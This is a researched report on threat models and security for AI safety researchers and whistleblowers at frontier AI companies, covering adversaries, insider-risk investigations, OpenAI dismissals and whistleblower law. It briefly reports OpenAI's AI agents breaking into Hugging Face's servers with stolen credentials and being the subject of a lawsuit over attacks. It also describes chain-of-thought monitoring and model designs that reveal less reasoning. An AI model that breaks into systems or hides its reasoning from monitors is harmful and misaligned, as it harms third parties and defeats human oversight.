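# Security threat models for AI safety researchers and whistleblowers at frontier AI companies

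## Who is at risk and what a threat model contains

A threat model is a structured account of what a person must protect, from whom, how an attack could happen and what harm it would do. Engineers make them for software, and individuals can do the same for their own lives. *Threat model*, a glossary entry by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights nonprofit, explains that nobody can guard against every trick and every adversary, so a person has to work out who might want their data, what those people want from it and how they might get it.

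The people at risk work in or around frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some are employees who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Others test the models from outside or campaign against the way the companies build them. All of them handle information that someone more powerful wants to obtain or keep quiet.

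### The people and what they hold

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to managers, officials, the press or the public. Some have already come from frontier AI companies. In 2024, several current and former employees of these companies signed an open letter claiming a "right to warn" about advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cited the letter in arguing for clear and secure reporting channels.

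Other industries give a rough idea of who whistleblowers tend to be. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. At least 90% worked for the organisation they reported, and roughly four in five of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Nearly all understood the general scope of the wrongdoing. Lists of notable cases may favour senior people with dramatic stories, so these figures may not hold for whistleblowers in general.

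An employee at that level of an AI company knows things that rivals and foreign states would pay for. The most valuable single item is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work, but these are enormous files that a company can lock away. Techniques are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, explains that the know-how behind AI progress is in code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can give some of it away. The same employee may also hold the evidence for a warning, such as a bad test result or a memo that managers ignored. Until the warning appears with a name on it, the identity of its source is also a secret the employee holds.

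External evaluators are outside people or organisations that a company allows to test its models or examine its safety practices. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper from the British defence institute RUSI, names four of them. METR measures how much substantial work a model can do by itself, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals, AVERI audits safety and security, and Irregular tests hacking ability.

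The information an evaluator holds depends on their access. With black-box access, evaluators can only query the model and read its answers, while white-box access lets them examine its weights, architecture, training data and development documents. Some evaluators now see internal records too. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI let researchers from two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records of an incident in which its AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. Evaluators also hold their own unpublished findings, which could embarrass a developer just before a release.

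Outside critics are academics, campaigners and small nonprofits who scrutinise the companies without inside access. They have no model secrets unless somebody leaks one to them. Their assets are draft bills, correspondence with legislators, campaign strategies and the names of funders. They often also know which insiders have talked to them.

Lawyers, journalists and support groups who help researchers and whistleblowers are also at risk. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* introduces one such group, which supports insiders at AI companies and has surveyed employees there. A helper may know the identities of several sources, so one break-in can expose people who made no security mistakes themselves. EFF (2025) notes in a planning sheet that a threat to one person can also affect the people that person trusts, and vice versa.

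### The parts of a threat model

A threat model for a person has six parts, and EFF's *Your Security Plan* explains most of them in everyday terms. An *asset* is something the person values and wants to protect, usually information. An *adversary* is a person or body that threatens the asset. *Capability* is what the adversary can do, and *motive* is what the adversary hopes to gain. Motive affects how an attack looks to its target, since a spy wants to copy files unnoticed and a harasser wants the victim to notice. The *route* is the path from the adversary to the asset, such as a fake login page, a stolen phone, a bribed colleague or a court order. The *consequence* is the harm a successful attack does to the person and to anyone else whose secrets were stored in the same place.

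In an invented example, an evaluator at a ten-person nonprofit has six weeks to test an unreleased model. The asset is the login to that model. The adversary is a criminal who wants to sell access to it, working alone with some skill and a few thousand dollars. The route is an email, sent on the first day of testing, with a link to a copy of the developer's login page. If it works, the criminal uses the model under the evaluator's name, the developer cuts off the nonprofit, and the tests never finish. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) includes a nearly identical scenario and rates it as within the means of a moderately skilled attacker.

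The threat model changes if the same evaluator's adversary is the developer, which suspects the evaluator of describing the model's failures to a journalist. The asset is now the evaluator's messages with that journalist. The developer's capabilities are a contract, a legal department and the activity logs of its own systems, and its route may be as simple as a formal letter or a search of a chat workspace it administers. The consequence is loss of access and perhaps a lawsuit. The login that fake websites cannot capture, which would stop the criminal, does not help here. Keeping the messages off any system the developer runs would help, though it would not stop the criminal. The main use of a threat model is to match protections to the adversary, which is why advice that begins with a list of apps tends to disappoint.

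EFF also asks how likely an attack is, which it treats separately from whether the attacker is capable of it. For example, a mobile phone company can see all of a customer's call records, but it is unlikely to publish them to damage the customer's reputation. Human rights defenders combine such judgements in a risk formula. EFF also asks how much trouble the person is willing to take to protect themselves, and who their allies are.

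The answers change over time, and quickly for a whistleblower. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, but more than 80% of the last ones went outside it. At first, only a few managers may have a reason to act against the employee. Once a regulator or a newspaper has the story, the legal department and strangers who have read about it also have a reason. EFF recommends setting a date to revisit the plan, but for someone who is about to report, it is better to revisit it with each new recipient.

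### The adversaries

Foreign intelligence services want AI companies' secrets and can seek them through people. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda paper for the field, state actors are seeking access to American AI companies, and ordinary background checks may not keep them out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the methods that work through people: bribes, extortion, seduction, planting a job candidate, approaching former employees, and elicitation, which means drawing out secrets in seemingly casual conversation. The experts at their workshop ranked this kind of human intelligence above every other category of threat. The ranking reflects their judgement about secrets in general, not a count of attacks on safety researchers, though a safety researcher who knows the same secrets is an equally good target.

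A person's own government has powers at home that a foreign intelligence service does not, such as compelling people to hand over documents, searching travellers at the border or refusing visas. A researcher who holds one country's passport and lives in another has two governments to consider. EFF lists both law enforcement and "your government" as possible adversaries.

The company is an adversary when an employee, an evaluator or a critic threatens its secrets, its reputation or its plans. Most of its tools are lawful. It writes the confidentiality agreement, owns the laptop and pays the salary. The agreement can deter people before anyone enforces it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists as an obstacle to such reviews that employees may fear breaching their contracts if they speak to the external reviewers. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers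 in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation, meaning dismissal or other harm because they had reported; the figure is a range because the facts of some cases were unclear. The sample consists of famous cases and may over-represent those that went badly, so the figure is a poor forecast for any single employee.

Hired contractors include private investigators, corporate intelligence firms and hack-for-hire companies, which break into accounts for a paying client. A client with a motive but no hacking skills can hire someone who has them, and the victim may never learn who paid.

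Private individuals acting alone are the hardest to predict. A stalker, an angry user or a hobbyist hacker may have little skill and no plan, but some harms need no skill. Four of the 30 whistleblowers in the sample received death threats, and three of those four had worked for private companies.

EFF adds people who mean no harm but can cause just as much, such as a friend whose careless habits expose a shared conversation.

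### RAND's scale for capability

How strong an attacker to prepare for depends partly on the attacker's money and staff. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defined five levels of "operational capacity" (OC) after interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level describes the maximum capability of an operation in that class.

| Level | People and time | Budget | Typical operations |
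|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers, groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial espionage; also insiders |
| OC4 | About 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
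| OC5 | About 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The levels are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do everything an OC2 operation can. They grade operations rather than actors, and a state capable of OC5 operations will rarely use one against a single researcher. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only a handful of operations. Attackers often need neither level. Using the same scale, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered social engineering, or tricking people into giving up access, feasible even at OC1.

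RAND wrote the report to help AI organisations protect their model weights from theft, not to protect individuals. When experts scored how likely each attack was to succeed, they assumed the victim was an average technology company with basic security. A critic working from home has no security staff and may be much less secure. The scores also measure progress towards stealing the weights, so they don't show how easily someone could unmask a source.

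The scale also fits legal power badly. OC4 and OC5 operations have state resources, including legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, but most of RAND's analysis of states assumes a foreign state working in secret. RAND warns that organisations will find defence significantly harder where the intelligence services have a history of operating domestically. A subpoena costs far less than $10 million and can obtain documents that a burglar could not. The scale also omits a company's power over its own employees, since an employer can read a work laptop without hacking it.

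The scale may also be dated, because it counts people and dollars, and AI agents now do some of the work of intrusion. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. If a lone attacker can direct agents like these, the staff numbers in the table will understate what an attacker with a small budget can do. The ranking of the five levels should hold up better than the figures.

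For whistleblowers, the most relevant entry is OC3, where RAND places insiders, including "disgruntled employees", alongside criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment. In the standard threat model of an AI company, a person who carries documents out of the building is therefore an attacker, whatever their purpose.

### The company as protector and investigator

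Job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI describe security teams that both protect employees and investigate them. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence* would join a team that guards "our people, our data, and our infrastructure". The investigator would watch for external threats to employees, and also interview employees and analyse logs of their activity. OpenAI's security team protects "technology, people, and products". Its *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* would detect insider threats and supply evidence to the personnel and legal departments. Its *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* post covers unreleased hardware, and the duties include tracing suspected leaks through employee activity, door-access records and data on who communicated with whom.

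The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a claim that the news site The Information got from one unnamed person. That person said OpenAI's security staff feed a news story into a custom ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack and email, and it suggests who had access to the leaked facts. It is unclear whether the method has ever caught anyone. The job advertisements are much firmer evidence, though they describe what the companies want done and not how any investigation went.

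The companies have a good case for working this way. RAND's experts disagreed about a great deal but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk that deserves significant effort. A spy's best tool is an employee's account, so monitoring the account is largely the same job as protecting the employee. Pressure also comes from outside the companies. *AI Security Priorities* favours closer vetting of staff, including checks for links to foreign intelligence, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that frontier companies' security lags behind the capabilities of the models they run internally. At the highest protection levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, a company would restrict its researchers' travel and communication, which would hinder foreign recruiters but also make it harder for employees to talk to evaluators.

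This double role sets AI company staff apart in the pages that follow. EFF's method involves listing adversaries, among which it includes "your boss", and then allies. An AI company employee may have to put the same security team on both lists. Suppose a stranger claiming to be a recruiter sends a suspicious file to an employee who has also been talking to a journalist. The security team is the best place to take the file, because it has the tools and has probably seen similar attempts. But a proper examination of the employee's phone or laptop could also reveal the contact with the journalist. If the employee keeps quiet to protect that contact, a possible spy goes undetected, which is bad for the company and may be worse for the employee.

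The line between legitimate contact and a leak is disputed. When OpenAI dismissed researchers in October 2026, the company cited the handling of sensitive information, while one of the researchers said the stated reason was how he had communicated with METR. External evaluators face a weaker version of the problem, since the developer that secures their accounts can also see how they use those accounts. Outside critics don't have a company looking through their devices, but they also have no company security team to call when they receive a strange message.

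## Dismissals, exit agreements and leak investigations at AI companies

The best-documented disputes between a frontier AI company and its safety staff come from OpenAI, and the earliest concerned departing employees. OpenAI asked them to sign an exit agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. A confidentiality agreement covers only secrets, but a non-disparagement clause can bar criticism based on public information. Employees who refused to sign could expect to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

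Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He left in April 2024, writing that he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he also said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company in future.

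Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back vested equity and did not intend to take it from people who declined to sign, as VCPost's *Former OpenAI Workers Issue Stark Warning* (2024) reports. Kokotajlo could not have counted on that assurance when he made his choice. Even if OpenAI never took back equity, that is weak evidence of leniency, because a company has no reason to take equity from people who signed and kept quiet. OpenAI soon announced that it would drop the non-disparagement clause and the equity provision, and conceded that the terms had been inappropriate.

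By August 2024 Kokotajlo was using the freedom to criticise OpenAI that he had held out for. Fortune (2024) reports that he and a former colleague, William Saunders, wrote to Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, a bill to put guardrails on the most powerful AI models. They told Wiener that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith". The letter would have been risky to send under a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. The adversary in this episode was the employer, acting through a contract.

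### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the "Right to Warn"

The month Kokotajlo left, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, after an internal investigation into leaks. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems that become more intelligent than people. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

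Aschenbrenner later gave his own account, which the AI newsletter writer thezvi relayed in *OpenAI #8*. He said he had written a memo about the company's security and taken his concerns to the board, and that HR had given him a warning. The leak, he said, was a document he had shared with three outside researchers. He called it a harmless brainstorming paper, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

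Leopold Aschenbrenner does not deny sharing the document, so the disagreement is over how sensitive it was and whether OpenAI would have dismissed him for it if he had never gone to the board. The company could have had a real leak to punish and also have been glad to see him leave. Silicon describes him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who took part in the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and Transformer reports that Aschenbrenner appears not to have signed the letter in which 95% of staff demanded Altman's return. These facts might lead some people to suspect office politics, but neither shows that politics played any part in the decision.

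In June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat counted eleven current or former OpenAI staff, one current Google DeepMind researcher who had previously worked at Anthropic, and one former DeepMind researcher. They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", in words that Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

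- to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and to take away no vested pay because of such criticism;
- to set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent body;
- to let current and former staff raise such concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets;
- to refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

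The last principle is the most contentious, since a company that accepts it agrees to tolerate employees disclosing its secrets and lets them judge when the other channels have failed. The anonymous channel was easier to justify. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the investigation that cleared Altman to rejoin the board had given employees no confidential way to pass on what they knew.

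Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the letter's signatories for accusing the company of recklessness without offering many details. The criticism is fair, because readers can't check a warning that contains no facts. The signatories said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Such agreements would make the letter vague whether or not the underlying facts were serious.

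### A safety executive's dismissal in January 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the planned release of erotic content on ChatGPT. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

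This case is harder to judge from outside than Aschenbrenner's, because he and the company agreed that he had sent a particular document to particular people. Here the alleged offence has nothing to do with safety or secrets, and the evidence for it would be in personnel files that also concern the colleague. A company could not publish a well-founded complaint without exposing the person who made it, and it could give the same reason for staying silent about an invented one. The public knows little beyond the fact that she objected to the release and that OpenAI then dismissed her.

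### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, researchers who had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

All three had campaigned to preserve a safety technique called chain-of-thought monitoring. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it to catch a model planning something it should not do. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that the industry should protect this technique, and Wang was a co-author. New model designs threaten it because they can reason for longer while writing less down.

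The fullest account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent it to Greenblatt, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt and he had removed the company's secrets.

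Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt through METR, which had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. The two communicated through OpenAI's workplace chat and Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages after a set time. Inside OpenAI, Korbak argued that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

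On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security investigators summoned the three and others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

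The three researchers say they were given different explanations for their firing. Korbak says the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and that he got no details of what he had said or when, and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He later told the Journal that the company objected to his dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels", a narrower charge because it concerns the app and not the conversation.

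Balesni says OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any, and KJZZ quotes him inviting the company to write to the three directly with any specific concerns. He and Korbak both say that OpenAI leaders also cited their disappearing messages.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. Wang says she asked the company to remove the access nearly a year before her dismissal, but that nobody did. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake and, she says, reported it at once. OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the executive's email, but a spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the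 access itself. It is therefore unclear what the company objected to.

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, in which they denied being the source of the Astra story. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had worked with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. Associated Press adds that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They urged OpenAI to honour its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to keep its researchers talking openly with the rest of the field.

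The three also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". Both sides could be sincere, and the most likely explanation may be that the company's written policy differed from everyday practice. An employee could then have broken a clear policy while doing nothing unusual.

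OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It said it remained "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also endorsed the letter's recommendations, though thezvi thought it would have done so whether or not it meant to follow them.

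The company has legitimate reasons for saying no more. Employers usually keep such matters private, describing the information could disclose it again, and any detail could end up in a lawsuit. Privacy explains the company's public silence, but not why, as the three say, it never told them in writing what information it accused them of mishandling. Fear of litigation might explain that, but without those details the accusation is harder to answer.

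The text of the policies, the investigators' findings, the Signal messages and the authorisation that Balesni says he received could settle the dispute, but none of these is public. The messages may no longer exist.

### What the timing shows

Critics of OpenAI rely heavily on the sequence of events. Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) point out in an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, that Altman called "employee-like access" for evaluators a great idea on 12 September. Two weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an independent evaluator. Two days after that, the company dismissed its point of contact with an independent evaluator. The three writers help AI whistleblowers or have worked inside a frontier lab, so they are advocates, but nobody disputes these dates.

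The timing of the dismissals alone is weak evidence of motive. Korbak, Balesni and Wang had been outspoken for months, so a dismissal on almost any day would have come soon after something they had said. OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of criticism. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. Wang put the number of signatories to the July letter on pacing AI development at 1,386, perhaps 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier companies. If signing alone had led to dismissal, far more than three people would have been dismissed.

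It would be more informative to know whether any of the other employees the investigators questioned used Signal with outsiders, and whether OpenAI kept those who had never campaigned about safety. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" across Silicon Valley. If many of his colleagues used them and kept their jobs, his dismissal would look selective. If OpenAI had told staff plainly not to discuss work on Signal and had dismissed others for doing so, the company's account would be much stronger. The company says Signal was not an approved channel and that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

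Balesni has allowed that the cause may not have been reprisal. After the Journal's story, he wrote that part of him hoped for "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. An investigator under pressure to find a leaker can identify the wrong person without any wish to silence them, though the result for the employee is much the same.

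One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the access Altman had promised.

Fear among the remaining staff is harder to measure, and the two accounts here are secondhand and come from interested parties. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties, and Wang worries that employees will not tell the auditors what is really going on.

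In November, California sued OpenAI over attacks by its AI agents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If a state with subpoena powers struggles to get information from a company, employees who are willing to talk become more valuable to regulators and more worrying to the company.

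### How an insider-risk programme finds a person

An insider-risk programme is a company's system for detecting staff who steal, leak or mishandle information. It relies mostly on records the company already keeps. Access logs record who opened, copied or downloaded a file, and when. Mailbox permissions show who can read other people's email. Wang's case illustrates how an employee can keep such a permission after the need for it has ended and then have it held against them. Company email, calendars and chat show which outsiders an employee deals with. The company cannot see conversations on a private phone unless the employee unlocks it, but an employee may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer.

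Leak investigators typically work backwards from the published story. They pick out the facts that only insiders knew, find the documents that contained them and list the people who opened those documents. They then check who on the list had contact with the journalist, or with someone who might have passed the information on. They leave interviews and requests to see phones until last, when the list is short.

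Each step of a leak investigation narrows the list of suspects, but the search for outside contacts falls heavily on safety staff. Suppose 40 employees opened a leaked document, one of them told a reporter, and ten of the 40 are safety researchers who talk to outside experts every week as part of their work. If the leaker could equally be any of the 40, each researcher has a 1 in 40 chance of being the leaker. If investigators assume the leaker has outside contacts, they will put each researcher's chance at 1 in 10, though at least nine of the ten are innocent. The assumption may also be wrong, since a leaker can contact a reporter on a phone the company doesn't know about.

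Disappearing messages are a sensible protection against a thief or hacker who gets hold of a phone, because they limit how much there is to steal. But they also leave gaps in the evidence available to an investigator, so a researcher who follows ordinary security advice may be unable to prove that a conversation was harmless.

These records can expose a whistleblower as readily as a spy, because they show what people did but rarely why. Both may open files outside their usual work, copy them and contact a stranger. They differ in who receives the material and for what purpose, which an access log doesn't show. Whistleblowers may be easier to catch than spies, who can copy files slowly over months and have good reason to seem contented. Whistleblowers have often complained to managers about the same subject that later appears in the press, and the managers will remember who complained.

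AI speeds up leak investigations. OpenAI reportedly has a custom version of ChatGPT for tracing leakers, and the company said in October 2026 that its internal models helped identify an employee who planted a listening device.

### Why companies investigate their own staff

A covert recording device at OpenAI is the strongest recent evidence for the companies' side. OpenAI found it on 30 September in an executive conference room in San Francisco, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with installing it, according to CNA's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested by FBI for planting covert recording device*. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer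 data. He has not been convicted, and the authorities did not attribute the device to any government in their announcement.

The device was discovered a day before the three researchers lost their jobs. The discovery cannot have prompted the inspection of their phones, which happened about a week before the dismissals. Prosecutors say the device was placed in the room around 28 September, after the inspection. The discovery may have made executives less patient, though nobody involved has said so.

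An older case at Google shows how an insider can evade routine controls for a long time. In March 2024 federal agents arrested Linwei Ding, an engineer Google had hired in 2019, on charges of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. According to the charges described in SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024), Ding copied text from company files into a note-taking app, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A colleague swiped his badge so that he seemed to be at the office while he was in China. A Chinese firm allegedly paid him $14,800 a month for about his last year and a half at Google. Google noticed in December 2023, questioned him and referred the case to the FBI. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

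Foreign states also recruit people who are not engineers. *Former Twitter worker convicted of spying for Saudi Arabia* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022) reports on Ahmad Abouammo, who had managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. His conviction supports the companies' wish to watch everyone with access to sensitive information. Security teams also guard against physical attack. Earlier in 2026, prosecutors charged a Texas man with throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home.

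Companies can also argue for controlling how researchers communicate even when no spies are involved. A short conversation can give away a valuable technique, so a well-meaning researcher who lets one slip to an outside expert does the same commercial damage as a thief. Since a company can't examine every conversation, the practical alternative is to control the channels, with approved apps, named contacts and records of what people said. On this view, it is reasonable to discipline a researcher for using Signal even if every message was innocent. The drawback is that the company then holds a record of every conversation in which an employee might tell an auditor something the company would prefer to keep quiet.

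OpenAI's prominence in these cases is a poor basis for ranking it against Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI as an employer, because its dismissed staff have talked to the press and published letters. A company whose exit agreements hold, or whose investigations end in a private settlement, leaves much less public evidence. Anthropic's best-known recent departure was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who left in September 2026 with a public warning that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity.

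Anthropic has since tried a clearer rule on outside contact. In October it announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access" to its systems and offices, and told employees to share information with them except in listed categories. One of those categories is model architectures, the internal designs of its models, because of the high risk of leaks. A written list protects employees as well as the company, because they can point to it if accused of saying too much. The list would not have helped Korbak, Balesni and Wang give the warning they wanted to give, because the danger they described was in the architecture itself.

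## What whistleblower law covers and where it stops

Anti-retaliation law helps an employee against their employer, but not against other adversaries, such as someone trying to break into their accounts. It does not prevent a dismissal, but it lets a dismissed employee seek compensation and sometimes reinstatement, and the prospect of such a claim may make a company more careful. The employee has a claim only if they met the law's conditions before speaking.

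Whistleblower law protects a report only if it meets conditions on who is reporting, what they report and whom they tell. Lawyers call such a report a protected disclosure. An employee who tells the wrong person about a real danger may have no protection. No general federal whistleblower law covers American private-sector employees. As the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains, Congress has passed separate statutes for particular industries, such as railways and food processing, but has not yet passed one for AI.

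### California

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry. An employee can report a suspected violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency, or to a manager or colleague with authority to deal with it. A company that retaliates may have to pay lost wages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

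Section 1102.5 does not cover dangers that involve no violation of the law. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a company whose tests show that a model gives very effective help with making biological weapons once users get around its safeguards. If the company can lawfully release the model, the section does not protect an employee who warns the government.

SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, fills part of this gap. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, every employee can report violations of SB 53 itself, while "covered employees" can also report a catastrophic risk even if no law has been broken. Under Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee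 who can investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish the employee for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* sets a high bar for a catastrophic risk, defining it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The list includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. It omits expert advice on conventional explosives, a gap that the Institute for Law & AI had criticised in an earlier draft.

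The definition of a covered employee is even narrower, including only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition unprecedented. A researcher who runs the company's bioweapons tests surely qualifies, but an engineer who finds the results while fixing a server may not.

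The earlier draft also protected contractors, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The legislature also lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50, so the final law covers more risks than the draft did.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must update the reporting employee every month and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter. This comes close to the anonymous route to the board that the "Right to Warn" signatories requested in 2024. But the company operates the channel, and it could compare an anonymous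 report with its records of who opened which file.

An employee who wins a lawsuit under SB 53 can recover legal fees, and a court can order the company to stop retaliating. The order stays in force while the company appeals (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*).

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI, contains no whistleblower protections. Employees there rely instead on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which does not mention AI and also protects former employees and individual contractors. Since 2022 it has covered reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not the danger breaks a law. Employees can report to a supervisor or a public body, but must usually try to alert the employer before going to a public body. Remedies include reinstatement and lost pay. A researcher in New York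 who reports a danger that breaks no law therefore has wider protection than most researchers in San Francisco.

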